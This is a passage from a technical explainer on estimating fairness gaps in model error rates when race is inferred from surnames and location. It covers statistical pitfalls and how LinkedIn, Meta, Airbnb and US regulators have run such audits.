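Suppose the classifier's error rate in the Ash and Birch example depends on district and surname, but is the same for members of both groups who share a district and surname. The table would look the same, but the true gap would be 6.9 points, so the weighted estimate would be right and BIRDiE's estimate of 10.8 points would be wrong. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within an area, weighting and the regression behind BIRDiE disagree unless the probabilities are all 0 or 1 or the weighted estimate shows no gap. Because the table is consistent with both assumptions, an auditor has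 to decide which is more believable.

A credit model that never receives a name may still violate BIRDiE's assumption, because broad racial categories combine people with different backgrounds. Suppose a lender's model wrongly flags many recent immigrants because their credit histories are short. Among Asian borrowers, surnames can indicate national origin, and people from some countries are more likely to have arrived recently. Surname would then help predict wrong flags even among Asian borrowers in the same neighbourhood. First names create a similar problem because parents' choices can reflect income or education.

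To look for this problem in North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin, mainly using 1930 census records. Among voters of the same race and location, surname group predicted party registration only slightly, with most correlations around 0.01. Adding the surname groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. That is reassuring for party registration, but another outcome could be more closely related to national origin.

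Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer could not have detected a failure of this kind in their Los Angeles mortgage test, because they gave applicants random surnames within each racial group. McCartan and colleagues recommend checking real results against a small, high-quality random survey in which people report their race, even when the main dataset has millions of records.

### Trying a range of probability errors

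An auditor who has no labels and trusts none of these assumptions can use sensitivity analysis to find how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Wastvedt and colleagues base their version on their formula for the error in a group's weighted rate. That error depends on e₁, the average error in p among people the model wrongly flagged, and e₀, the average error in p among people it correctly did not flag.

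The auditor chooses a plausible range for each error, calculates the bias for each combination, and corrects the estimate. The bias is the estimate minus the true value, so the correction must subtract it. In case 2, group 1's estimated rate is 13% and the bias is −2.4 points, so the corrected rate is 13 − (−2.4) = 15.4%, which matches the true rate. Wastvedt and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign, which would give 10.6%. The wrong sign makes no difference if the range of biases is symmetric around zero, but otherwise it shifts the corrected estimates in the wrong direction.

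Repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data also accounts for random error. The final interval runs from the lowest confidence limit across all combinations to the highest.

In the running example, the probabilities have the right average among everyone with a negative outcome. If p is too low for the people the model wrongly flagged, it must be too high for the others, so e₁ determines e₀. The corrected gap is then 6 − 40 × e₁ points.

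| Largest error allowed in e₁ | Range of gaps |
|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 4 to 8 points |
| ±0.10 | 2 to 10 points |
| ±0.15 | 0 to 12 points |
| ±0.20 | −2 to +14 points |

Group 1 has the higher false positive rate as long as the average p among the wrongly flagged is less than 0.15 too high. In case 3 the average is 0.14 too high, which nearly eliminates the gap.

Wastvedt and colleagues let e₁ and e₀ vary separately and use published figures for the group's true share of the people counted. But that share, the average p and the overall error rate together determine how e₁ and e₀ are related. Some of the allowed combinations may therefore be impossible, which would make the intervals wider than necessary.

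### The osteoporosis model

Wastvedt and colleagues audited their own replication of an older osteoporosis screening tool. The model predicts whether a doctor will diagnose the disease within six months of a fracture. They estimated its error rates on 100,000 records, using race probabilities from BISG and a modified version of BIFSG. They compared white, Black, Hispanic, and American Indian and Alaska Native women, but left out Asian and Pacific Islander and multiracial women because they could not find accurate osteoporosis rates for those groups.

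Two of the five levels of error tested came from the differences between average probabilities and true group shares in HealthCare.gov data. The other three were assumed relative differences of 5%, 10% and 20%. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, a 20% error means an average probability of 8% or 12%.

The results depended heavily on whether errors in the race probabilities were related to the model's mistakes. If they were unrelated, some differences between the groups' false positive rates remained even at high levels of error. If they were perfectly correlated, the intervals for all four groups overlapped at an error level of 20%, so the data no longer showed that any group had a higher rate than another. At the level of error observed for the modified BIFSG, there was little bias either way.

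Wastvedt and colleagues think the errors are probably unrelated in this case, and they describe 20% as extremely high. An error of 20% may be extremely high for a whole population, but a false positive rate depends on the error among the people the model wrongly flagged, who may be few. In case 2, the average p equals the true share in the town and in each district, but among the wrongly flagged it is 65% while the true share is 77%, a relative error of 16%. Xin and colleagues also found that BIFSG's mistakes vary with a ZIP code's racial make-up and economic conditions, so a national average is a poor guide to the error in one part of a dataset.

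Wastvedt and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit on the bias, based on the gap between the average p and the group's true share of the people counted. This limit is valid if p errs in the same direction among people wrongly flagged and people correctly left unflagged. In case 2, the errors have opposite signs and cancel in the average, so the limit would be zero even though the actual bias is 2.4 points. A close match between the average p and the group's true share therefore doesn't justify using this limit.

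A few well-chosen labels can replace much of this guesswork. Suppose the auditor of a larger town with the same proportions as case 2 learns the true group of 50 people chosen at random from those the model wrongly flagged. About 77% of them will belong to group 1, plus or minus 12 points. If the probabilities correctly give each group's share of all people with a negative outcome, the gap must be between about 6 and 15.5 points. This range is slightly narrower than the one from the weighted and linear estimates, and it does not depend on the sign of either covariance.

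## Sampling error, faulty outcome labels and unrepresentative records

The estimates in the running example come from 200 wrong flags among 2,000 people. Another 2,000 people from a similar town would give somewhat different estimates, even with perfect membership probabilities. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

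### The standard error of a weighted gap

When group membership is known, the two groups contain different people, so the random errors in their rates are independent. With probability weights, everyone counts towards both rates. A few extra wrong flags in South raise both groups' rates, and part of that error cancels in the gap between them. In the running example, the standard errors of the weighted rates are 0.92 points for group 1 and 0.60 for group 0. Combining them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 1.10 points for the gap, but the correct figure is 0.79.

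The bootstrap avoids this algebra. The auditor draws 2,000 people at random from the data, with replacement, calculates the weighted gap in that sample, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give an interval.

For simple measures, a formula works as well as bootstrapping. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared the two methods on a ratio between two groups' rates in a well-known set of census income records. The formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap samples gave 0.349 to 0.385.

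If the same person appears in several records, the auditor should sample people rather than records. In the hospital data used in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates involves groups with 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

In case 2, where the true gap is 10.8 points, the three estimates are as follows.

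| Method | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels | 10.8 points | 1.32 | 8.2 to 13.4 |
| Weighted | 6.0 points | 0.79 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Linear | 16.7 points | 2.20 | 12.3 to 21.0 |

The weighted estimate has the narrowest interval, but the interval does not contain the true gap. The weighted gap is 0.6 times the difference between the districts' error rates, so its random error shrinks by the same factor. The linear estimator divides that difference by 0.6, so its standard error is about 1.67 times the standard error with known labels.

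These ratios follow from the two formulas in Elzayn and colleagues. Let r be the square root of the share of variance in membership that the proxies explain. If errors are about equally variable throughout the data, the weighted gap's standard error is the known-label standard error multiplied by r, and the linear gap's is the known-label standard error divided by r. In the example, the share is 0.36, so r is 0.6. In the study of tax audits, the share was about 60%, so the ratios would be roughly 0.77 and 1.29.

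In the extreme case, where everyone has a probability of 0.5, the estimated gap is zero in every sample, so its standard error is also zero.

A small standard error is sometimes justified. In case 1, the weighted estimate is correct and more precise than a comparison using known labels, because the assumption that neighbours fare alike is true and adds information. But the width of the interval does not show whether the assumption holds.

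### More data does not remove the bias

The next table shows how often a 95% interval around the weighted estimate would contain the true gap in case 2, for different numbers of people with a negative outcome. The figures for the smallest samples are approximate.

| People | Margin of error | Chance that the interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 73% |
| 200 | ±4.9 points | 52% |
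| 500 | ±3.1 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | 1% |
| 2,000 | ±1.6 points | almost zero |

The estimate is 4.8 points too low at every sample size, but with 100 people the interval is often wide enough to include the true gap.

In the simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues described earlier, which used samples of up to 10,000 people, sampling error was larger than bias in most scenarios. The exceptions were scenarios where group membership was strongly related to the outcome in ways the proxies did not capture, as in case 2. A company with millions of users has much less sampling error, so bias is likely to be its main concern.

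The membership probabilities also contain sampling error if the auditor estimated them from a limited set of labelled people. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* that ordinary intervals ignore this error. Their "dual bootstrap" resamples the labelled people, refits the model that produces the probabilities, and applies it to a resampled audit dataset.

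They tested it in simulations where the weighted estimator had no bias. With 100 labelled people and 5,000 people to audit, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true gap only 54% of the time, compared with 94% for the dual bootstrap. Auditing more people made the ordinary intervals worse, because they became narrower while the error in the probabilities stayed the same.

BISG's probabilities come from millions of census records, so this correction usually changes them little. Lu and colleagues conclude that BISG's main source of error is probably bias, not random variation. The correction made a larger difference for the American Indian and Alaska Native group, whose average standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.11 in a simulation with 1,000 people. In many neighbourhoods the census survey found no members of this group, so BISG gives residents there no weight in the group's average. The dual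 bootstrap allows for members the survey may have missed, which brings more people into the average. This helped in the simulation because outcomes were unrelated to race or place. In a real audit, the extra people might mostly belong to other groups and have different outcomes.

### Groups with very few members

Suppose a group makes up 1% of 2,000 people with a negative outcome, and the model wrongly flags 10% of the 2,000. If group membership is known, the auditor has 20 members to measure and a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the proxies are useless and everyone is assigned a 0.01 probability of membership, the weighted rate has a margin of only 1.3 points. This margin is ten times narrower because the weighted rate is then the error rate for all 2,000 people, not for the group.

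Wastvedt and colleagues expect sampling error to outweigh bias for groups this small. That is plausible when the proxies identify members reasonably well, but with weak proxies the bias can be large while the calculated standard error is small. To check for this, an auditor can compare the expected number of members, Σp (here 20), with the effective number of people contributing to the average, (Σp)² ÷ Σp² (here 2,000).

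Even when everyone's group is known, precise estimates can require a lot of data. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), Ji, Smyth and Steyvers simulate a model with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group has a positive outcome. An auditor would need at least 96,000 people with known outcomes to have a 95% chance of estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point. If the smaller group made up only 1% of the data, the same calculation would give about 1.7 million.

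Most methods for small groups therefore also use data from larger ones. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4 of the 20 members above, a rate of 20%, and that true rates typically differ between groups by about 3 points. Because a sample of 20 is so noisy, a standard compromise gives the 20% a weight of about one sixth and the remaining weight to the overall rate of 10%, which produces an estimate of 11.7%. With 2,000 members and the same raw rate, the estimate would be 19.5%.

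This reduces the average error across many groups. But like the weighted estimator, the method gains precision by making groups look more alike, so it can hide the differences an auditor is looking for. If the model wrongly flags 20% of the small group, 11.7% is a serious underestimate.

More elaborate methods borrow information more selectively. Herlihy and colleagues use a structured regression across combinations of characteristics such as age, sex and race, and report reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people. *SureMap* (2024) also uses results from other organisations that have audited the same model on their own data. Ji and colleagues use data on people whose outcomes are unknown. They adjust the model's risk scores separately for each group to match known outcomes, but assume that the adjustments are similar across groups. They then use the adjusted scores to help estimate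 how often the model is right about the people whose outcomes are unknown.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start from the overall error rate:

FPR(a) = overall FPR × group's share of the wrongly flagged ÷ group's share of all people with a negative outcome

For group 1 in the running example, the weighted estimates of the two shares are 65% and 50%, so the formula gives 10% × 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 13%, the same as before. The new method estimates the shares with regressions that use most of the data. It can also use records of people who never received a prediction to estimate how group membership relates to other characteristics. In simulations with 200 patients, the older estimator sometimes had too little data to produce a result, even for the largest group, while the new one always produced one. But the new method assumes that group membership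 gives no further information about the outcome once other recorded characteristics are known, although the researchers' simulations suggest that moderate violations do little harm.

### Wrong outcomes

Error rates also depend on Y, the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. For example, the osteoporosis model described earlier predicts a diagnosis, so a woman with undiagnosed osteoporosis counts as healthy.

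Wrong outcome labels can create a gap in measured error rates even if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose a lender's model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in each group, but 40% of group 1 defaults, compared with 10% of group 0. The lender's records give the wrong outcome for a random 10% of borrowers.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Really defaulted / really repaid | 400 / 600 | 100 / 900 |
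| True false positive rate | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |
| Recorded as repaid | 540 + 40 = 580 | 810 + 10 = 820 |
| Flagged among them | 54 + 32 = 86 | 81 + 8 = 89 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 14.8% | 10.9% |

In each sum, the second number counts defaulters whom the lender recorded as repaying. The model correctly flagged most of them, but the audit counts those flags as mistakes. Group 1 has more defaulters, so it has more of these miscounted flags, which produce a gap of 4 points.

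The false negative rates are distorted more severely and in the opposite direction. The true rate is 20% in both groups, but the rates calculated from the records are 30% for group 1 and 55% for group 0. Half of group 0's recorded defaulters repaid, and the model correctly left most of them unflagged. The model therefore appears unfair to group 1 by one measure and much less accurate for group 0 by another. Better membership probabilities would not help, since the auditor in this example already knows everyone's group.

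In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive audits are to errors in outcome labels. They kept each model fixed, randomly flipped up to 30% of the outcome labels in the test data, and measured how much the model's apparent calibration error changed. The change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset. In the income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%.

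### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. Sometimes the outcome exists but nobody records it, as with an undiagnosed disease. In other cases there is no outcome, because someone who never got the loan cannot repay it or default. The auditor then has to estimate what would have happened.

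If the lender rejects everyone the model flags, no flagged applicant has an outcome, and the false positive rate among approved borrowers is zero for every group. Suppose instead that loan officers sometimes overrule the model. Each group has 800 applicants who would repay, and the model flags 80 of them, so the true rate is 10% in both groups. The officers approve 50% of flagged applicants in group 0 but only 20% in group 1, and approve everyone without a flag. The apparent false positive rates are

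Group 1: 16 ÷ (16 + 720) = 2.2%

Group 0: 40 ÷ (40 + 720) = 5.3%

The audit suggests that the model favours group 1, but the difference arises because loan officers gave group 1 fewer second chances.

One remedy is to weight each approved person to represent similar people whom the lender rejected. A flagged borrower in group 1 had a one-in-five chance of approval, so they count five times, while a flagged borrower in group 0 counts twice. Both rates return to 10%. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson use a similar weighting for medical treatment, which can prevent the event that a model predicted and make a correct warning look like a false positive. They count untreated patients more heavily if patients like them usually receive treatment.

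This works only if the approved applicants resemble the rejected ones they represent. Loan officers may well overrule the model for applicants who seem especially likely to repay. Without group labels, the auditor would also have to estimate each group's approval rate among flagged applicants from the same membership probabilities.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined about 80,000 loans from a US online lending platform and found that loans to Black borrowers and men yielded lower profits than loans to other groups. Its conclusions cover only loan pricing, because the data cannot show whether the platform's approval decisions were discriminatory.

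### Any gap, or a gap that is too large?

Many audits test whether the gap is exactly zero. With enough data this test will detect a gap of a tenth of a point, and with too little it will miss a serious one. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a model a "certificate of fairness" if the confidence intervals contain zero. Less data makes the intervals wider, so a company whose model has a real gap is more likely to get the certificate if it supplies less data. In case 2 with only 100 people, the weighted interval runs from −1 to 13 points, so the model would get the certificate despite a true gap of 10.8 points.

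The alternative is to choose a tolerance in advance and test whether the gap exceeds it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor can conclude that the gap is too large if its lower confidence limit is above 5, and that it is acceptable if its upper limit is below 5. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

A tolerance does not correct a biased estimate. In case 2, with 2,000 people and known labels, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 8.6 points, above a tolerance of 5 points. The weighted estimate gives a lower limit of 4.7 points, so the auditor could not report a violation.

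Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, designed such tests for two purposes. The strict test is for a regulator considering a penalty, who needs to avoid false accusations. The more sensitive tests are for a company looking for early signs of trouble, which may prefer some false alarms to missed problems. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the strict test detected 29% of the violations and the most sensitive test detected 59%.

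They also applied the tests to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Among those the model rated high-risk, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants reoffended. Under the strict test, the 90% lower limit on this gap was 2.5 points, so they could conclude that the gap exceeded a tolerance of 1 point but not that it exceeded 3.

That limit is probably too high, because the method ignores sampling error in the rate for white defendants. In the public data, 1,369 of 2,174 high-risk Black defendants and 505 of 854 high-risk white defendants reoffended, a gap of 3.8 points. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers the 90% limit to about 1.3 points. The 95% limit is 0.6 points, so at that level the gap no longer clearly exceeds even the 1-point tolerance.

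An audit's pass-or-fail verdict can also change for trivial reasons when the result is close to the tolerance. *Same Model, Different People* used a tolerance of 5 points and reran audits of the same models with different settings for numerical computation. In one comparison, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence intervals contained 5 points changed, and none of the other 43 did.

### Chosen samples and changing models

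All these calculations assume that the records represent the people the model affects. A company that selects the records for its own audit can deliberately violate this assumption. Suppose the lender in the running example gives the auditor records for 100 people from each district. A representative sample would include about 5 wrong flags from North and 15 from South. The lender instead picks records with 7 and 10 wrong flags, which reduces the weighted gap from 6 points to 1.8. A random sample would produce a gap that small about 4% of the time, so a standard check against the full data might not detect the manipulation.

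Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, developed methods for doing this that change the data as little as possible while raising the ratio of the groups' selection rates to a required level. They found that under some conditions a manipulated sample can pass statistical tests of whether it matches the full dataset. Those tests require access to the full dataset, so an auditor who sees only the company's sample cannot run them. Auditors can avoid the problem by drawing the sample at random themselves.

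An accurate audit can become out of date if the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, then tried to repeat the audit a year later. Of the four models audited in September 2025, providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini recommends that auditors repeat an audit whenever the model changes, and that providers identify the model version in every response.

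## How companies and regulators have run these audits

LinkedIn's audit system is called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE). Badrinarayanan and colleagues designed it to calculate the weighted estimator on encrypted data, so that no employee holds a list of members with their likely race and the model's results for them. Meta and Airbnb already had systems with similar aims, and US regulators had been using BISG in lending cases for a decade.

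### How LinkedIn matches encrypted records

An audit has seven steps and involves two teams inside the company. The testing team, which is responsible for data privacy and responsible AI, holds the race data. The product team holds the predictions and outcomes of the model being tested.

1. The testing team takes the answers of members who stated their race in the company's survey and changes a few of them at random. This is a form of differential privacy, which means adding noise so that nobody can be certain what any one person's data contained.
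2. It calculates BISG probabilities for everyone else. It then lowers any probability above a cap and spreads the difference randomly over the other groups. This includes the survey answers, which start as probabilities of 1.
3. It encrypts the member IDs with one key and the probabilities with another, sends the table to the product team and deletes the original.
4. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and returns the table.
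5. The product team encrypts its own table of IDs and model results and sends that to the testing team.
6. The testing team adds its key to the product team's IDs. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
7. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, combines them with the still encrypted model results and returns one encrypted figure for each racial group. The product team decrypts these figures.

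In the last step, the testing team can see probabilities but not names or model results. BISG gives the same probabilities to everyone with the same surname and ZIP code, so an employee might recognise a very unusual combination from its probabilities, but would learn only that someone with that surname and ZIP code was in the test. LinkedIn hopes eventually to keep the probabilities encrypted then too.

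The totals could also reveal an individual member's group probabilities. If the product team ran an audit, removed one wrongly flagged member and ran it again, the drop in each group's total would be that member's probability of belonging to that group. LinkedIn therefore requires approval for each new measurement and a minimum number of records, and forbids repeated runs that change only a few entries.

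LinkedIn rejected two simpler designs. One would have put all the data in an isolated location and analysed it there unencrypted. The other would have stored the randomised survey answers permanently, which would have left some members with a false race on file. With 100 processes running in parallel, the encrypted system can match two tables of 20 million rows in under an hour.

### Why sums suit the encryption

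LinkedIn encrypts the model results with an additive homomorphic scheme. Anyone can add numbers encrypted this way, or multiply them by an unencrypted number, without decrypting them. These two operations are enough to compute the numerator of the weighted estimator. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 of belonging to group 1, and the model wrongly flagged the first two. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability and adds the products. The total is an encrypted 1.0 (0.2 + 0.8), which only the product team can read.

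The AUC is harder to compute because it depends on which of two people has the higher risk score, and this scheme cannot compare two encrypted numbers. LinkedIn left such measures to more advanced protocols.

Many useful measures are still possible with the encryption. The product team could encrypt whether each member's true outcome was negative and whether the model wrongly flagged them. Weighted sums of these would give the denominator and numerator of a real false positive rate, so the encryption does not explain why LinkedIn's formula has everyone in the denominator. The linear estimator also needs only sums, as does a standard error, because the testing team can square its own probabilities before multiplying them by the encrypted results.

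### What privacy costs in accuracy

A setting called ε controls how many survey answers the system changes. With six racial categories, the chance that an answer stays the same is

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5)

LinkedIn set ε to 4.5, which keeps 94.74% of answers and changes 5.26% to one of the other five categories, each equally likely. A lower ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. At ε = 2, the system would change 40% of answers.

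The cap is 0.825 by default, and 90% of members have a highest BISG probability below that value. The cap makes survey answers hard to tell apart from BISG estimates and prevents the system from assigning anyone to a group with certainty.

To see how both steps affect a gap, suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 20% and 10%, and everyone has stated their group.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
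|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 5% of labels swapped | 19.5% | 10.5% | 9 points |
| No labels swapped, but each counts as 0.825 | 18.25% | 11.75% | 6.5 points |
| Both | 17.93% | 12.08% | 5.85 points |

The cap does more damage here than the swapping. Both effects should be smaller in LinkedIn's data, since only about 6% of US members have stated their race. Swapping therefore changes about 0.3% of all records. The cap changes roughly 15%, many of them BISG probabilities that were only slightly above it. But the records it changes are also the most informative about group membership.

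Randomisation distorts measured error rates more for small groups than this example suggests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 survey respondents belong to a small group. About 95 of them keep their label, while about 104 people from other groups are given it by chance, so more than half the people with the label are not members. If the group's true error rate is 20% and everyone else's is 10%, the gap measured with the randomised labels is 4.8 points rather than the true 10.

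An auditor who knows how often the system swaps labels can correct for the swaps on average. In the two-group example, dividing 9 points by 0.9 recovers the true 10, and the standard error grows by the same factor. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left this correction to future work. The cap is harder to reverse, because probabilities of 0.85 and 0.99 can both end up just below 0.825.

### LinkedIn's demonstration

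Before using BISG, LinkedIn compared it with several variants on members who had answered the survey. Adding first names, as BIFSG does, made no meaningful difference. Using first name and surname without location fitted the answers slightly better overall but did worse for smaller racial groups. Members chose whether to answer, so the ranking might differ among those who didn't.

The company then demonstrated the system on a hypothetical classifier, skipping the homomorphic encryption to make the numbers easier to compare. It reported "false positive rates" of 0.00121 for White members and 0.00126 for Black members, but these are shares of all members in each group.

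The gap is 5 wrong flags per 100,000 members, and the paper gives no standard errors. Suppose the auditor knew everyone's race and had n people in each group. The standard error of the gap would be

√[(0.00121 × 0.99879 + 0.00126 × 0.99874) ÷ n]

An auditor would need about 3.9 million people per group for the gap of 0.00005 to equal two standard errors. With one million per group, the gap would be about one standard error, which could easily arise by chance. The 3.9 million is approximate because LinkedIn rounded its figures. The auditor would need 6.2 million people per group if the unrounded gap is 0.00004, and 2.7 million if it is 0.00006.

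The demonstration shows that the calculation produces plausible numbers. Because it used a hypothetical classifier, the demonstration doesn't show whether LinkedIn's real models treat White and Black members differently. Osoba and colleagues published an expanded account of the system in 2026, so LinkedIn was still developing it then.

### Meta's system for housing ads

Meta built its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to settle a housing discrimination lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged that the company's algorithms used protected characteristics to decide which Facebook users saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta agreed to develop the system and pay a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum.

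Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, given the advertiser's choices. It repeats the comparison during the campaign and adjusts delivery to make the two audiences more alike. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that the company estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) and protects the totals with differential privacy. Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to employment and credit ads by October.

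The measure is "variance", which here means the distance between the two audiences' demographic make-up. With two groups, it is simply the difference in one group's share. The settlement sets targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance is small enough. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with at least 300 impressions between May and August 2024. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one user.)

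| | Required coverage | Achieved coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, although for 36% of the ads the estimated racial make-up of the two audiences still differed by more than 5%.

Meta counts people towards a race using a BISG cut-off of 50%, so its system has the weaknesses of the threshold estimator. Suppose half the eligible audience for an ad lives in each district of the running example, but 58% of impressions go to South. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the cut-off puts everyone in South in group 1 and gives a variance of 8 points, which would fail a 5% test. Weighting by the probabilities gives 4.8 points, which would pass and is correct if both groups within each district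 see the ad equally often.

Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to the cut-off, but accepted 50% because it was consistent with academic, industry and regulatory literature. Following convention does not show that the cut-off measures Meta's audiences accurately. Guidehouse also found that the privacy noise can make coverage look better when many ads have few impressions, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero. Guidehouse concluded that this did not affect its verification.

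Other criticisms would apply even if Meta knew everyone's race. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer published by the non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) points out that the VRS counts impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance between men and women is zero. Meta could also reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most, which would help nobody.

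Ebadolahi also objects that each ad counts equally towards coverage, however large its audience. Suppose 90 ads have 1,000 impressions each and 10 have a million each. Meta could reach 90% coverage by fixing only the small ads, which account for less than 1% of impressions. This flaw in the target doesn't show that Meta exploited it. Guidehouse's separate figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions were slightly better than those for the wider set, but they still combine moderately large ads with enormous ones.

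The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would continue through June 27, 2026. The planned period of Meta's commitment to the court has therefore ended, and Meta had extended the VRS to employment and credit ads voluntarily. Meta last updated its announcement in December 2023, so it is unclear whether the system is still running in late 2026.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

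Airbnb wants to know whether guests have more trouble booking when hosts perceive them as being of a particular race. An outside partner looks at a guest's first name and profile photo and records the race they suggest. Airbnb says that the partner works under a confidentiality agreement, and that a specialised team at the company receives the race labels only after everything linking them to an account has been removed.

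Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) published the method in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* so that other companies could copy it, and thanked reviewers from several privacy and civil rights organisations. The data must satisfy two privacy rules. Under k-anonymity, each combination of identifying details that appears in the data is shared by at least k people. Under p-sensitivity, each group of people who share a combination also has at least p different values of the sensitive fact, here perceived race. Without the second rule, a group could consist entirely of people perceived as Black, and knowing that someone belonged to it would reveal their perceived race.

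Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often US guests succeeded in booking after they clicked "Reserve".

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived to be white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in success rates | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Ratio of failure rates, Black to white | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly halved, but the ratio of failure rates, calculated here from the same figures, changed much less. Guests perceived to be Black were still 37% more likely to fail. Failures became rarer for everyone, which reduces the gap in percentage points even when the ratio hardly changes.

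Airbnb attributes part of the improvement to its own changes, such as making more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them reserve without a host's approval. It also prompted hosts to answer requests they would previously have left unanswered. The results show that guests perceived to be Black are turned away less often than before, but not that hosts discriminate less, because these changes can raise the success rate without changing how hosts choose between guests.

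Airbnb's web page *2024 update* (2024) still described the project in the present tense in September 2026. The latest results the company had published were for 2023.

| | LinkedIn | Meta | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of group data | BISG and randomised survey answers | BISG with a 50% cut-off | Another person's impression of name and photo |
| What the system compares | Models' errors and other results | Who sees an ad and who could see it | Success in booking |
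| Main privacy step | Encryption, with noise in the survey answers | Noise in the totals | Outside partner, with account links removed |
| Use of the results | Measurement only | Changes to ad delivery during a campaign | Changes to the service |

Of the three companies' systems, only LinkedIn's can measure a classifier's error rates. Meta and Airbnb compare what happens to people in different groups, without a true outcome that would show whether each decision was a mistake.

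### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large car lender, with $80 million going to borrowers and $18 million to penalties. Ally bought loans from car dealers and let the dealers mark up the interest rate. The agencies alleged that Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher mark-ups than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. The agencies estimated the borrowers' race with BISG.

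The Ally case was the first in a series of car-lending cases that continued until 2016, according to Xin and colleagues. Critics, including Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, questioned whether estimated race was reliable enough to justify such large payments. In 2018 Congress repealed the CFPB's guidance on this type of car lending, although the law against credit discrimination remained in force.

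The critics had some evidence. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data, by Baines and Courchane in 2014 and by Zhang in 2018, in which regressions on BISG race tended to exaggerate racial gaps. They also cite a 2024 study by Greenwald and colleagues that found the opposite for loan approvals, using race judged from images as the benchmark. As earlier sections showed, the direction of the error varies with the data, so these studies can't establish whether the agencies overestimated the gap at Ally without the true race of Ally's borrowers.

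### Evidence about a system and proof about a person

When a settlement pays borrowers, someone also has to decide who gets the money. An estimate can be good evidence that a lender's pricing or model harms a group but poor evidence about any one borrower.

The two can be far apart, as in case 2 of the running example. The model wrongly flags 150 people in South, and the auditor gives each of them a probability of 0.8 of belonging to group 1, but 136 of them actually do. If group 1's false positive rate in South had been 7%, the same as group 0's, the model would have wrongly flagged 56 group 1 members there, so the excess is 80.

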